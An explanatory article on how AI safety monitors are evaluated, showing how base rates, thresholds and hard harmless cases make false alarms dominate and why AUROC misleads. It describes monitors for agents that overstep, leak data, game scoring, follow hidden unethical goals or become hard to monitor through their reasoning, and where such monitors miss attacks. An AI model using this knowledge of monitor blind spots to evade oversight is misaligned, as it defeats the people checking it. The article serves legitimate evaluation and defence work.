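# Why safety monitor performance depends on task difficulty and base rates

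## What a safety monitor does and how its errors are counted

A safety monitor is a program that reads the inputs, reasoning or actions of another AI system, called the monitored model, and flags bad behaviour. Companies that run large language models use monitors to catch users who want help with a cyberattack, web pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent (prompt injection), and agents that delete or leak things they weren't asked to touch. After a flag, the operator may block the request, stop the agent, run a more expensive check or call in a person. A flag is a reason to investigate, but it can be wrong. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a monitor that checks whether agents follow their users' instructions, warns that a flag does not establish that an agent disobeyed, and that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

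Developers publish figures for how often their monitors make these mistakes on test sets. These figures depend on what the testers put in the sets as well as on the monitor, so the same monitor can do very well in a test and much worse in use.

### From text to flag

Monitors differ in what they read, which can be the user's prompt, the model's output, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, the tool calls with which an agent runs commands or fetches pages, or the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Reading more material can make a monitor worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's own prose so that the agent could not persuade the monitor to approve something. When its engineers added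 the prose and the tool results back, the monitor did worse on a test set of real oversteps.

Most monitors use this material to compute a score that rises with suspicion, then flag every case that scores at or above a threshold set by the operator. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to choose this threshold, which starts from a budget for false alarms. The operator runs the monitor on a collection of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of them is flagged. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each type of error a weight and uses the threshold with the lowest weighted total. It gives the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as the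 rate of missed attacks.

Four kinds of monitor are common. One is a trained text classifier, a language model, usually a small one, that developers have trained further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built the classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* at Anthropic from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads the prompt and the monitored model's answer as the answer appears.

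A prompted language-model judge is an ordinary language model given written instructions on what to flag, with no extra training. It can apply a long policy and weigh context, but Kramár and colleagues point out that a judge about as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of the service if it read everything.

An activation probe is a very small classifier, often a weighted sum, that turns the monitored model's activations into a score. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses 8 billion operations per token.

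A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that reads another model's written reasoning and flags signs of bad behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for this to work: the model must need to write out its reasoning, the text must be readable, the text must match the computation behind the answer, the monitor must catch the harm, and reading the text must provide information that watching the model's actions does not.

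Those conditions have become harder to meet. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier models, and Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar concerns about their newest systems. Operators often combine different kinds of monitor. Cunningham and colleagues' production system screened all traffic with a probe and passed about 5.5% of it to a trained classifier.

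### Counting errors in 200 cases

Suppose a tester has 200 cases, 100 bad and 100 harmless. Somebody had to decide which were which, and each decision is a reference label, which the tester treats as the truth. Assigning these labels can take care. For one hard category of misbehaviour, in which a model games the way its work is scored, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, accepted a case as bad only if two experts independently agreed. The tester then runs the monitor on the labelled cases and sorts the results into a table (the numbers here are invented).

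| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 85 | 115 | 200 |

The 80 are true positives, the 20 are false negatives or misses, the 5 are false positives or false alarms, and the 95 are true negatives. Four quantities follow:

- Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: 5 / 100 = 5%.
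- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad: 80 / 85 = 94%.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly bad: 100 / 200 = 50%.

Many papers on AI monitors report the miss rate, or false-negative rate, which is one minus recall (20% here). Medicine uses the same table with different terms. Recall is called sensitivity, precision is positive predictive value, and the base rate is prevalence. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the test does not flag, or one minus the false-positive rate. The benchmark test that supplies the reference label is called the gold standard. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains these medical terms.

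Recall is calculated only from bad cases and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones, so testers can measure them on entirely separate collections, and often do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which researchers swapped one clearly dangerous command into each of 1,053 coding sessions. The company's monitor blocked 937 of those commands, a recall of 89%, while human testers had caught 143. Because every planted command was bad, the 89% does not measure false alarms. Anthropic had measured those earlier by running the monitor on 10,000 real tool calls made by its own staff's agents.

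Precision is calculated from both rows, so it changes with the base rate even when recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. The review *Medical Diagnostic Tests* therefore says that nobody can interpret a predictive value correctly without knowing the prevalence. Precision is also the figure that people handling the flags will notice first. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that, in four pairings of a dataset with a mainstream monitor, between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms fell on safe runs, which means precision was roughly 42% to 61%.

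The numbers in the table also depend on what counts as a case, which could be a single tool call or a whole task with dozens of them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how this choice changes the false-positive rate. If a monitor has a 5% false-positive rate per check, and a harmless task gives it ten independent chances to raise a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, which makes its false-positive rate per task about 40%. Someone comparing two published false-positive rates needs to know which unit each uses.

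### The ROC curve and AUROC

The table above shows the monitor's results at one threshold. With a higher threshold, the monitor might flag 60 bad cases and 1 harmless one, and with a lower threshold it might flag 95 bad cases and 30 harmless ones. Each threshold gives a recall and a false-positive rate, and this pair is called an operating point. Changing the threshold cannot improve both rates at once, because lowering it can only add flags and raising it can only remove them, for bad and harmless cases alike.

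A judge that answers only yes or no has no score threshold to adjust, but changing its instructions has a similar effect. Anthropic's coding monitor runs in two stages that receive the same input except for the last instruction. The first stage is quick and is told to err on the side of blocking. On its own, it flagged 8.5% of the real tool calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions from real sessions. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first stage flagged, using careful reasoning. Together, the two stages had a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%.

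The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the operating points of a score at once, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. When the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing, the point is at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right until the monitor flags everything, at the top right corner. A score unrelated to whether cases are bad gives a straight diagonal line. A good score gives a curve that rises steeply along the left side, because the monitor catches most bad cases before it starts flagging harmless ones.

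The area under this curve, AUROC, boils it down to one number. It equals the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S_bad > S_harmless) + ½ P(S_bad = S_harmless)

In the set of 200 there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair a bad case with a harmless one, and AUROC is the share of those pairs that the monitor ranks correctly. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how a monitor will perform at any particular threshold.

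A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no bad cases at a low false-positive rate. Suppose 5 of 100 harmless cases score above every bad case, and the other 95 score below every bad case. Each bad case then scores higher than 95 of the 100 harmless ones, so AUROC is 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1% must set the threshold among the top 5 harmless cases, where the monitor catches no bad cases. This happens because the strict thresholds operators want depend on the few highest-scoring harmless cases, while AUROC averages over all of them.

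Real monitors show the same gap. On a set of high-stakes user inputs, Gao tested a monitor that combined activations with the visible text. It had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of the bad cases at the threshold fixed for 5% false alarms. A probe on AI agents did far worse, despite an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts. Ten attempts at the same task were then grouped into one case, and the threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had required more than 38 such cases in advance, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but a reader would not expect a result this poor from an AUROC above 0.9.

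### Benchmarks and deployment

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled cases on which researchers compare monitors. Its builders usually collect similar numbers of bad and harmless cases. Yang and colleagues paired each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless answer to the same request, for 3,010 cases in all. Among the prompt injection test sets in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), one has 585 harmless items and 432 bad ones, and another has twice as many bad items as harmless ones.

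Recall is calculated only from the bad cases, so having just a handful of them gives a crude estimate. Anthropic could gather only 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, because an agent first had to attempt something dangerous and somebody had to notice. The monitor missed nine of them, or 17%, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. So the company also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The miss rate on those was 5.7%, which is a much more precise estimate but measures performance only on artificial cases.

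In deployment, the monitor reads whatever users and agents produce, and nearly all of it is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live traffic for a month from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. This flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms, and nobody can separate the two without labels. Reviewers could label the flagged queries and calculate the precision. But the other 1,999 queries in every 2,000 go unlabeled, and any misses are among them. An operator therefore knows neither the recall nor the base rate in deployment, and has only a rough idea of what kinds of bad cases the monitor misses. In Anthropic's own later tests, the coding monitor missed 7% of synthetic attacks, and Anthropic cautions readers not to take that as the miss rate on real traffic.

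Three things can differ between the benchmark and deployment even if the monitor stays the same. The first is the base rate. When the share of bad cases falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the precision of one detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) drops from 0.893 to 0.070. The second is the difficulty of the cases. At a single threshold, a probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 2.4% of attacks that used known tricks for getting past safeguards, and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The third is how certain the monitored model is. Yang and colleagues included a case of a model giving in to a misleading hint only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint, so it was able to get the answer right. A deployed model may follow a hint because it doesn't know the answer, and its reasoning and activations may then look quite different to a monitor.

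## How a low base rate turns most flags into false alarms

Three numbers determine a monitor's precision: the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate. Call them π, r and f, and suppose the monitor reads N cases. It flags a share r of the N × π bad cases and a share f of the N × (1 − π) harmless ones. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (π × r) / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

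When bad cases are rare, π is tiny and 1 − π is almost 1, so false flags can outnumber true ones even if f is small.

### One million sessions a day

Suppose a hypothetical company's agents run one million sessions a day, and 1 in 10,000 is bad. That makes 100 bad sessions and 999,900 harmless ones. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the bad sessions and 9,999 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%, so a reviewer has to open about 112 flagged sessions to find a bad one. On a benchmark with equal numbers of bad and harmless cases, the same monitor would have a precision of 98.9%.

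The calculation is easier with odds. The odds that a case is bad are the probability that it is bad divided by the probability that it is harmless, and a flag multiplies them by a fixed number:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (r / f)

The ratio r / f is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the monitor is to flag a bad case as a harmless one. Here it is 90% / 1% = 90. On the benchmark, the odds that a case is bad start at 1 to 1, and a flag raises them to 90 to 1. In deployment they start at 1 to 9,999, and a flag raises them to 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. The flag is equally strong evidence in both places, and a flagged session in deployment is 89 times as likely to be bad as an average one, but it is still probably harmless because the starting odds were so low.

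The likelihood ratio would have to be 9,999 for half of the flags to be right. With 90% recall, that means a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm in roughly 11,000 harmless sessions. Better recall would help little, since catching all 100 bad sessions with the false-positive rate still at 1% would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

The table gives the precision of a monitor with 90% recall.

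| Base rate | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.001% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

A hundredfold difference in the false-positive rate changes precision by about one percentage point in the top row and by a factor of about 90 in the bottom row. A balanced benchmark is therefore poorly suited to comparing monitors by precision, because the differences that matter most in deployment barely affect precision there.

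Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is even less useful. The monitor in the example is 99.0% accurate, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

All of these figures hold recall and the false-positive rate fixed while the base rate changes. That is reasonable only if both the bad and the harmless sessions in deployment resemble their counterparts in the test.

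### From psychology to intrusion detection

People tend to get this sort of problem wrong. In some experiments, students estimating another student's grades tended to ignore the overall distribution of grades once they had a description of the person, even one with little bearing on grades. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky attributed this to people judging a case by how well it fits their picture of a category. Ignoring the category's frequency became known as base-rate neglect, or the base-rate fallacy.

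Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the idea to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and has two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate of intrusive records is then 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector caught every intrusive record, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would give a precision of only 66%. With 70% recall and the same false-positive rate, precision would be 58%.

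A site might decide it can handle 100 false alarms a day. If it groups its records into 100,000 events of ten records each, this limit allows a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. But with only two real break-ins to find, precision would be about 2% at best. Axelsson concluded that developers should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to find, and that the false-positive rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. He compared his requirement with published test results and found that several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting the requirement.

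### PreAct-Bench and precision at a stated base rate

Developers of AI monitors can apply the same correction to a balanced benchmark. They measure recall and the false-positive rate on the benchmark, then put these into the precision formula with a base rate closer to the one they expect in deployment. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this and calls the result precision at π.

The benchmark tests whether a monitor can predict unethical behaviour. A language model wrote pairs of action sequences for the same task, one ethical and one serving a hidden unethical goal, in five domains that include cybersecurity, politics and academia. The monitor reads only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, someone running PhD admissions publishes criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step looks proper, but together they set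 up a way to admit favoured candidates.

The main results use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on equal numbers of ethical and unethical sequences. F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. On this balanced set, a monitor that flags everything has 100% recall and 50% precision, which gives an F1 of 0.667. The smallest general-purpose model tested, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five domains, above GPT-4o's average of 0.613. At a base rate of 8%, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.15.

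*PreAct-Bench* then converts precision to a base rate of 8% and calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical sequences and has at least 70% precision. None of the seven models in the comparison met both conditions. The last column below is a rough conversion of the published precision to a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.01% |
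| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma3-27B | 86% | 35% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 73% | 89% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 100% | no false alarms in the test |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 68% | 45% | 0.09% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 56% | 83% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 48% | 88% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 90% | 1.0% |

The base rate changes which monitor looks best. Gemma3-27B had the highest F1 of the seven monitors on the balanced set, at 0.839, but its false-positive rate was roughly 14%, and it drops to last place when F1 is recalculated at a base rate of 8%. The version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering had a lower F1 on the balanced set than the version that doesn't (0.627 against 0.727), but it raised far fewer false alarms and scores higher at 8%. So the benchmark's finding that reasoning makes monitors worse depends partly on its 50% base rate.

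The 8% base rate is weakly justified. It is an estimate of the share of user queries to chatbots that are malicious, and *PreAct-Bench* says in a footnote that this is only a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave. Agents that secretly work towards an unethical goal are probably much rarer than users who type something abusive. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, every model in the table that raised any false alarms would have a precision of about 1% or less.

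The finding that no model passed is also less conclusive than it sounds, because Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct missed the recall condition by two percentage points and GPT-5.4 met both conditions in the academic domain. GPT-5.4 was the newest model tested, and stronger models have come out since.

GPT-5.4's perfect precision deserves some caution too. Even with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless sequences, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that would mean a precision of about 2%.

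### False alarms in the audit

Factors other than a low base rate can also lower precision. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, the October 2026 audit of false alarms, examined 510 alarms from datasets in which bad cases were common and found that 239 were false.

Two of its four pairings of a monitor with a dataset used the *ATBench* dataset (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which was built from 1,000 records of agents at work. Of these records, 497 are unsafe, a base rate of 49.7%. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before they answer, has a similar split, with 57% of prompts and 45% of final responses unsafe.

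At a base rate near 50%, a monitor that flagged records at random would be right about half the time. In the audit's two pairings on ATBench, the monitors were right in 26 of 56 alarms and 32 of 76. These results show no sign that the flags were more accurate than random flagging, though the samples are small and the audit does not report the base rate of the portion of ATBench it used. Both monitors were small models with about 2 billion parameters.

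Larger models do better on the same data, but still not well enough for rare events. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 had a recall of 87.1% and a precision of 68.5%. Those figures imply that it flagged about 40% of the safe records, so its likelihood ratio was only 2.2. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about one flag in 4,500 would be correct.

The other two pairings used the *TraceSafe* dataset (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 1,000 records of agents using tools and covers 12 kinds of risk. One of the monitors tested on it, AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, raised 269 alarms, of which 45% were false, giving it a precision of 55%. The audit also ran this monitor on a third dataset, Agent-SafetyBench, where only 9% of its 2,427 alarms were false, a precision of 91%. A higher base rate or easier cases in Agent-SafetyBench would explain the difference. Without the base rates, nobody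 can tell how much each contributed, or predict the monitor's precision on a fourth dataset.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

AUROC doesn't change with the base rate. If each harmless case in a balanced benchmark were replaced with 9,999 copies, the monitor would still flag the same share of bad cases and the same share of harmless ones at any threshold. The ROC curve would therefore stay the same, but there would be 9,999 times as many false flags.

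*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases. A classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false-positive rate has a precision of 0.6 when there are 10 positive and 10 negative cases. With 5 positive and 15 negative cases, its precision falls to 0.33, although its recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

One recommended measure is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A score unrelated to whether a case is bad gives a flat line at the height of the base rate, so the baseline is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.0001 when 1 case in 10,000 is bad. The area under this curve is often called AUPRC.

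McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved a pair of formulas that show where the base rate enters:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

Both formulas average over thresholds t set at the scores of the bad cases. FPR(t) is the false-positive rate at threshold t, and the flag rate is the share of all cases that score above t. Only the second formula depends on the base rate π, which enters it directly and through the flag rate.

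The false-alarm audit provides a real example. Its method ranks a monitor's alarms so that reviewers see the probable false alarms first, which makes false alarms the class to find. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* reports an average AUROC of 0.617 and an average AUPRC of 0.644 on the four original pairings, where 47% of the alarms were false. On Agent-SafetyBench, where 16% were false, AUROC was 0.635 and AUPRC was 0.287. AUPRC was less than half as high even though AUROC was slightly higher, mostly because a smaller share of the alarms were false.

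McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, and they reject the common belief that AUPRC is the right measure whenever bad cases are rare. Suppose a developer fixes one mistake in a monitor's ranking, where a harmless case was placed just above a bad one. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the mistake was in the ranking, while AUPRC rises more if it was near the top. AUPRC therefore suits an operator who can review only the highest-scoring sessions. If a single missed attack would be a disaster, the bad cases with low scores matter more, and AUPRC gives them the least weight.

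They also show that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups with higher base rates. A company that chose its monitor by AUPRC might end up with one that had improved on coding sessions, where attacks were common, but not on customer-service sessions, where they were rare.

An operator can't calculate the expected precision from either area. The calculation requires the recall and false-positive rate at the chosen threshold, along with the base rate.

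### When low precision is acceptable

A precision of 0.9% could be fine if flags are cheap to check and intolerable if each one stops the agent. In the million-session example, the monitor flags 10,089 sessions a day, including 90 of the 100 bad ones. If a second program can check a flagged session for one cent, checking them all costs about $100 a day, or a little over a dollar for each bad session caught. If a person spends five minutes on each, the company needs more than 100 full-time reviewers. If a flag stops the agent automatically, the monitor interrupts 9,999 harmless sessions a day.

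The same choice arises in medical testing. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) compares two blood tests for latent tuberculosis, one with 81% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the other with 88% recall and a 14% false-positive rate. It calculates that switching from the first test to the second would add 37.7 false positives for each extra infection found in the United States, where about 5% of people had the infection, but only 1.5 in the Ivory Coast, where about 55% had it.

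They say that whether either trade-off is acceptable depends on local resources and priorities, and note that a positive result often leads to a further test. They recommend setting thresholds locally because countries differ too much for one threshold to suit them all. An AI company has the same problem if it uses one threshold for every product.

Axelsson expected that human operators would soon learn to ignore all alarms if most were false, even if there were few enough to investigate. He based this on studies of plant control rooms because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

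### Two-stage screening

The usual way to reduce the work of review is to add a second, more thorough monitor and raise an alarm only if both flag the session. The second monitor checks only the sessions the first one flagged, so its base rate equals the first monitor's precision.

In the example, the second monitor gets 10,089 sessions with a base rate of 0.9%, which is 89 times the original rate. Suppose it also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on those sessions. It flags 81 of the 90 bad ones and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so precision rises to 45%. Each flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, so two flags multiply the odds that a session is bad by 8,100. Overall recall falls from 90% to 81%, because the second monitor can drop bad sessions but cannot recover those that the first one missed.

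This calculation assumes that the second monitor does as well on flagged sessions as on ordinary ones, which is optimistic. The harmless sessions that reach it are the ones that looked bad to the first monitor. A security engineer's test of the company's own defences may look bad to both. If the second monitor flags 30% of these harder sessions instead of 1%, there are about 3,000 false alarms left and precision is only 2.6%. The second likelihood ratio has dropped from 90 to 3. (Two monitors can also miss the same bad requests, which matters most for systems that raise an alarm when either one flags.)

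*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* gives some evidence that this happens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, judged the 510 alarms without seeing the original monitors' scores. Its AUROC for separating false alarms from real ones was 0.57, compared with 0.55 for the original scores and 0.5 for guessing. This weak second judge added almost nothing, though a stronger one might do much better.

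Anthropic's two-stage coding monitor did considerably better. Its second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless tool calls that the first stage had flagged, but also increased the number of dangerous calls missed. With the error rates given earlier, the likelihood ratio rises from 11 for the first stage alone to about 208 for both. If 1 tool call in 10,000 were dangerous, precision would rise from 0.1% to 2%.

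## Why a false-positive rate set in testing does not hold in deployment

A monitor set to flag 1% of harmless cases in testing often flags a different share in deployment, although the precision figures in the previous section assume the rate stays the same. The 1% was measured on one collection of harmless cases, and the rate can change when users send different ones or when the company updates the monitored model. When bad cases are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a false-positive rate five times the tested rate means about five times as much review work.

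### Setting the threshold

An operator usually sets the threshold from the monitor's scores on a collection of harmless cases, called the calibration set. For a false-alarm budget α, the operator picks the score that only a share α of these cases reaches:

threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration scores

The procedure uses no bad cases, so the operator cannot predict recall from it. It also depends almost entirely on the few harmless cases that look most suspicious.

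Because those cases are few, the threshold depends partly on chance. Suppose an operator sets it for a 1% false-positive rate using 1,000 harmless cases, and deployment traffic comes from the same source. The true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of the calibration sets the operator might draw. A larger calibration set narrows this range, but it doesn't help if deployment traffic differs from the calibration cases.

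### Harmless cases that look bad

The most important difference is usually the share of hard harmless cases, which resemble bad ones without being bad. For a prompt injection detector, a student's question about how prompt injection works is one. If h is the share of harmless traffic that is hard in this sense, then

realised false-positive rate = (1 − h) × rate on ordinary cases + h × rate on hard cases

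The two rates can differ greatly. One detector in *PIDS-Bench* had an AUROC of 0.998 and flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. At the same threshold, it flagged 31.4% of harmless prompts about security and related subjects, taken from public collections of instructions and conversations, and 48.1% of harmless prompts written for the benchmark to resemble attacks.

At the first two rates, a service where 1% of harmless prompts concern such subjects would have a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The rate would rise to 4.3% if the share were 10%, and to 10.3% if it were 30%, which is conceivable for an assistant used by security engineers. The detector and threshold are the same in all three services. *PIDS-Bench* therefore warns that its rates cannot predict false alarms in an application unless one knows how common such language is there.

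Part of the problem is that harmless prompts can share vocabulary with attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, a simple keyword matcher caught only 3.5% of attacks and raised no false alarms in the ordinary test, but it flagged 22.9% of the hard harmless prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the classifier Granite flagged 2 of 113 harmless prompts containing one word typical of attacks and 12 of 113 containing three. Another classifier, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none in either group, so these false alarms aren't inevitable.

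Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. *PIDS-Bench* tested every threshold for its three trained detectors and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the security-related prompts from public collections. Training detectors on extra harmless prompts written to look like attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on other prompts written in the same way, but many remained on the prompts from public collections. A developer who writes both the training examples and the test could easily miss these remaining false alarms.

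Which harmless cases are hard for a monitor depends on what it measures. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a guardrail that compares an email agent's reply with the records the agent has retrieved. Close copying raises the score, because a malicious instruction could spread from agent to agent that way. But users also ask agents to quote things. At its default threshold, the guardrail flagged none of 48 ordinary acknowledgements written by GPT-6 Luna, but 37 of 48 replies to requests for a quotation.

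Xiao then chose a stricter threshold, using 192 harmless replies from each of two models and allowing at most three false alarms per model. The threshold produced no false alarms on those replies. On 192 new harmless replies per model, the guardrail flagged 15 from GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 from GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%). The new tasks were of the same four types in the same proportions, but the requests were worded differently and the records had a different format. The stricter threshold also reduced the number of harmful replies caught from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

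Tied scores in the calibration may help explain this. The rule placed the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, so zero alarms means that the top four scores were tied. If many replies scored near the top, slightly higher scores for the new format could have pushed many of them over the threshold. Half the tasks involved copying text, probably far more than in normal email, so 35.9% is not an estimate for a real email service.

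### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues ran a test similar to Xiao's, but with prompts from real chatbot users instead of artificial tasks. They used four detectors that read a model's internal computations, plus a baseline that measures how unusual the text is. The attacks came from twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. The four monitored models were open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now fairly old.

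The researchers set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on 500 harmless prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. One detector, MTK, compares how a model represents a prompt at successive layers with stored harmless and malicious examples. Its false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Across five detectors, including the baseline, and four models, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. It also did so in 19 of 20 on a second collection of real prompts.

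The small calibration set doesn't explain this. The researchers calculated that chance could explain false-positive rates of up to about 9%, but most were higher. When they calibrated MTK on equally small sets of real-user prompts, its false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold. A few disguised attacks don't explain it either, since removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak from the second collection made little difference.

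One cause was that MTK and one other detector, a linear probe, had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Dolly prompts therefore got lower scores than real users' prompts, and the threshold was set too low. A developer who draws training and calibration data from the same source may accidentally create the same problem.

Setting the threshold on real-user prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but greatly reduced its recall. On Llama-2, mean recall over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% with the Dolly threshold to 57.0% with the new one. The 96.5% figure is misleading on its own, because the Dolly threshold gave a false-positive rate of 23.6% on real users instead of the intended 5%.

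Recalibration works if the monitor still ranks bad cases above harmless ones. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The detector measures how often the model accepts words proposed by a smaller helper model. Acceptance drops when a trigger is present, but it is also lower and more variable for summaries than for structured tasks. A threshold suited to one task can therefore be badly wrong for another, although the average acceptance rate with a trigger is far below the normal range for every task tested. *SpecGuard* recommends keeping the detector and recalibrating it on representative traffic.

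A detector can also fail to rank unsafe text above harmless text. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unfamiliar. On harmless material from two new sources, false-positive rates ranged from 12% to 92%. With this material included, one detector's AUROC fell to 0.265 on the smallest model, far worse than guessing, so changing the threshold could not have fixed it. The researchers adjusted the scores separately for different kinds of input, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. False-positive rates then fell to 4.1% or less.

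The length of the input can matter as well as its subject. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to the long ones that Gemini receives in production. Training on long inputs was possible but cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

### How a high AUROC can go with low recall

After setting thresholds on real-user prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues compared recall at target false-alarm rates that an operator might choose. At a 1% target, no internal detector had a mean recall above 41.6%. The table shows the results on Llama-3, where the highest recall and the highest AUROC both occurred.

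| Detector on Llama-3 | Mean AUROC | Mean recall, 5% budget | Mean recall, 1% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Text baseline | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

At the 1% false-positive budget, the top three detectors by AUROC rank in reverse order by recall. MTK catches barely more than the text baseline, whose AUROC is not much better than guessing. The researchers had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect for this model, so the table is not a fair comparison of the methods, but it does show that AUROC is a poor guide to recall at a strict threshold.

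A bad case that scores higher than 94% of harmless ones contributes to a high AUROC, but a monitor with a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless cases will miss it.

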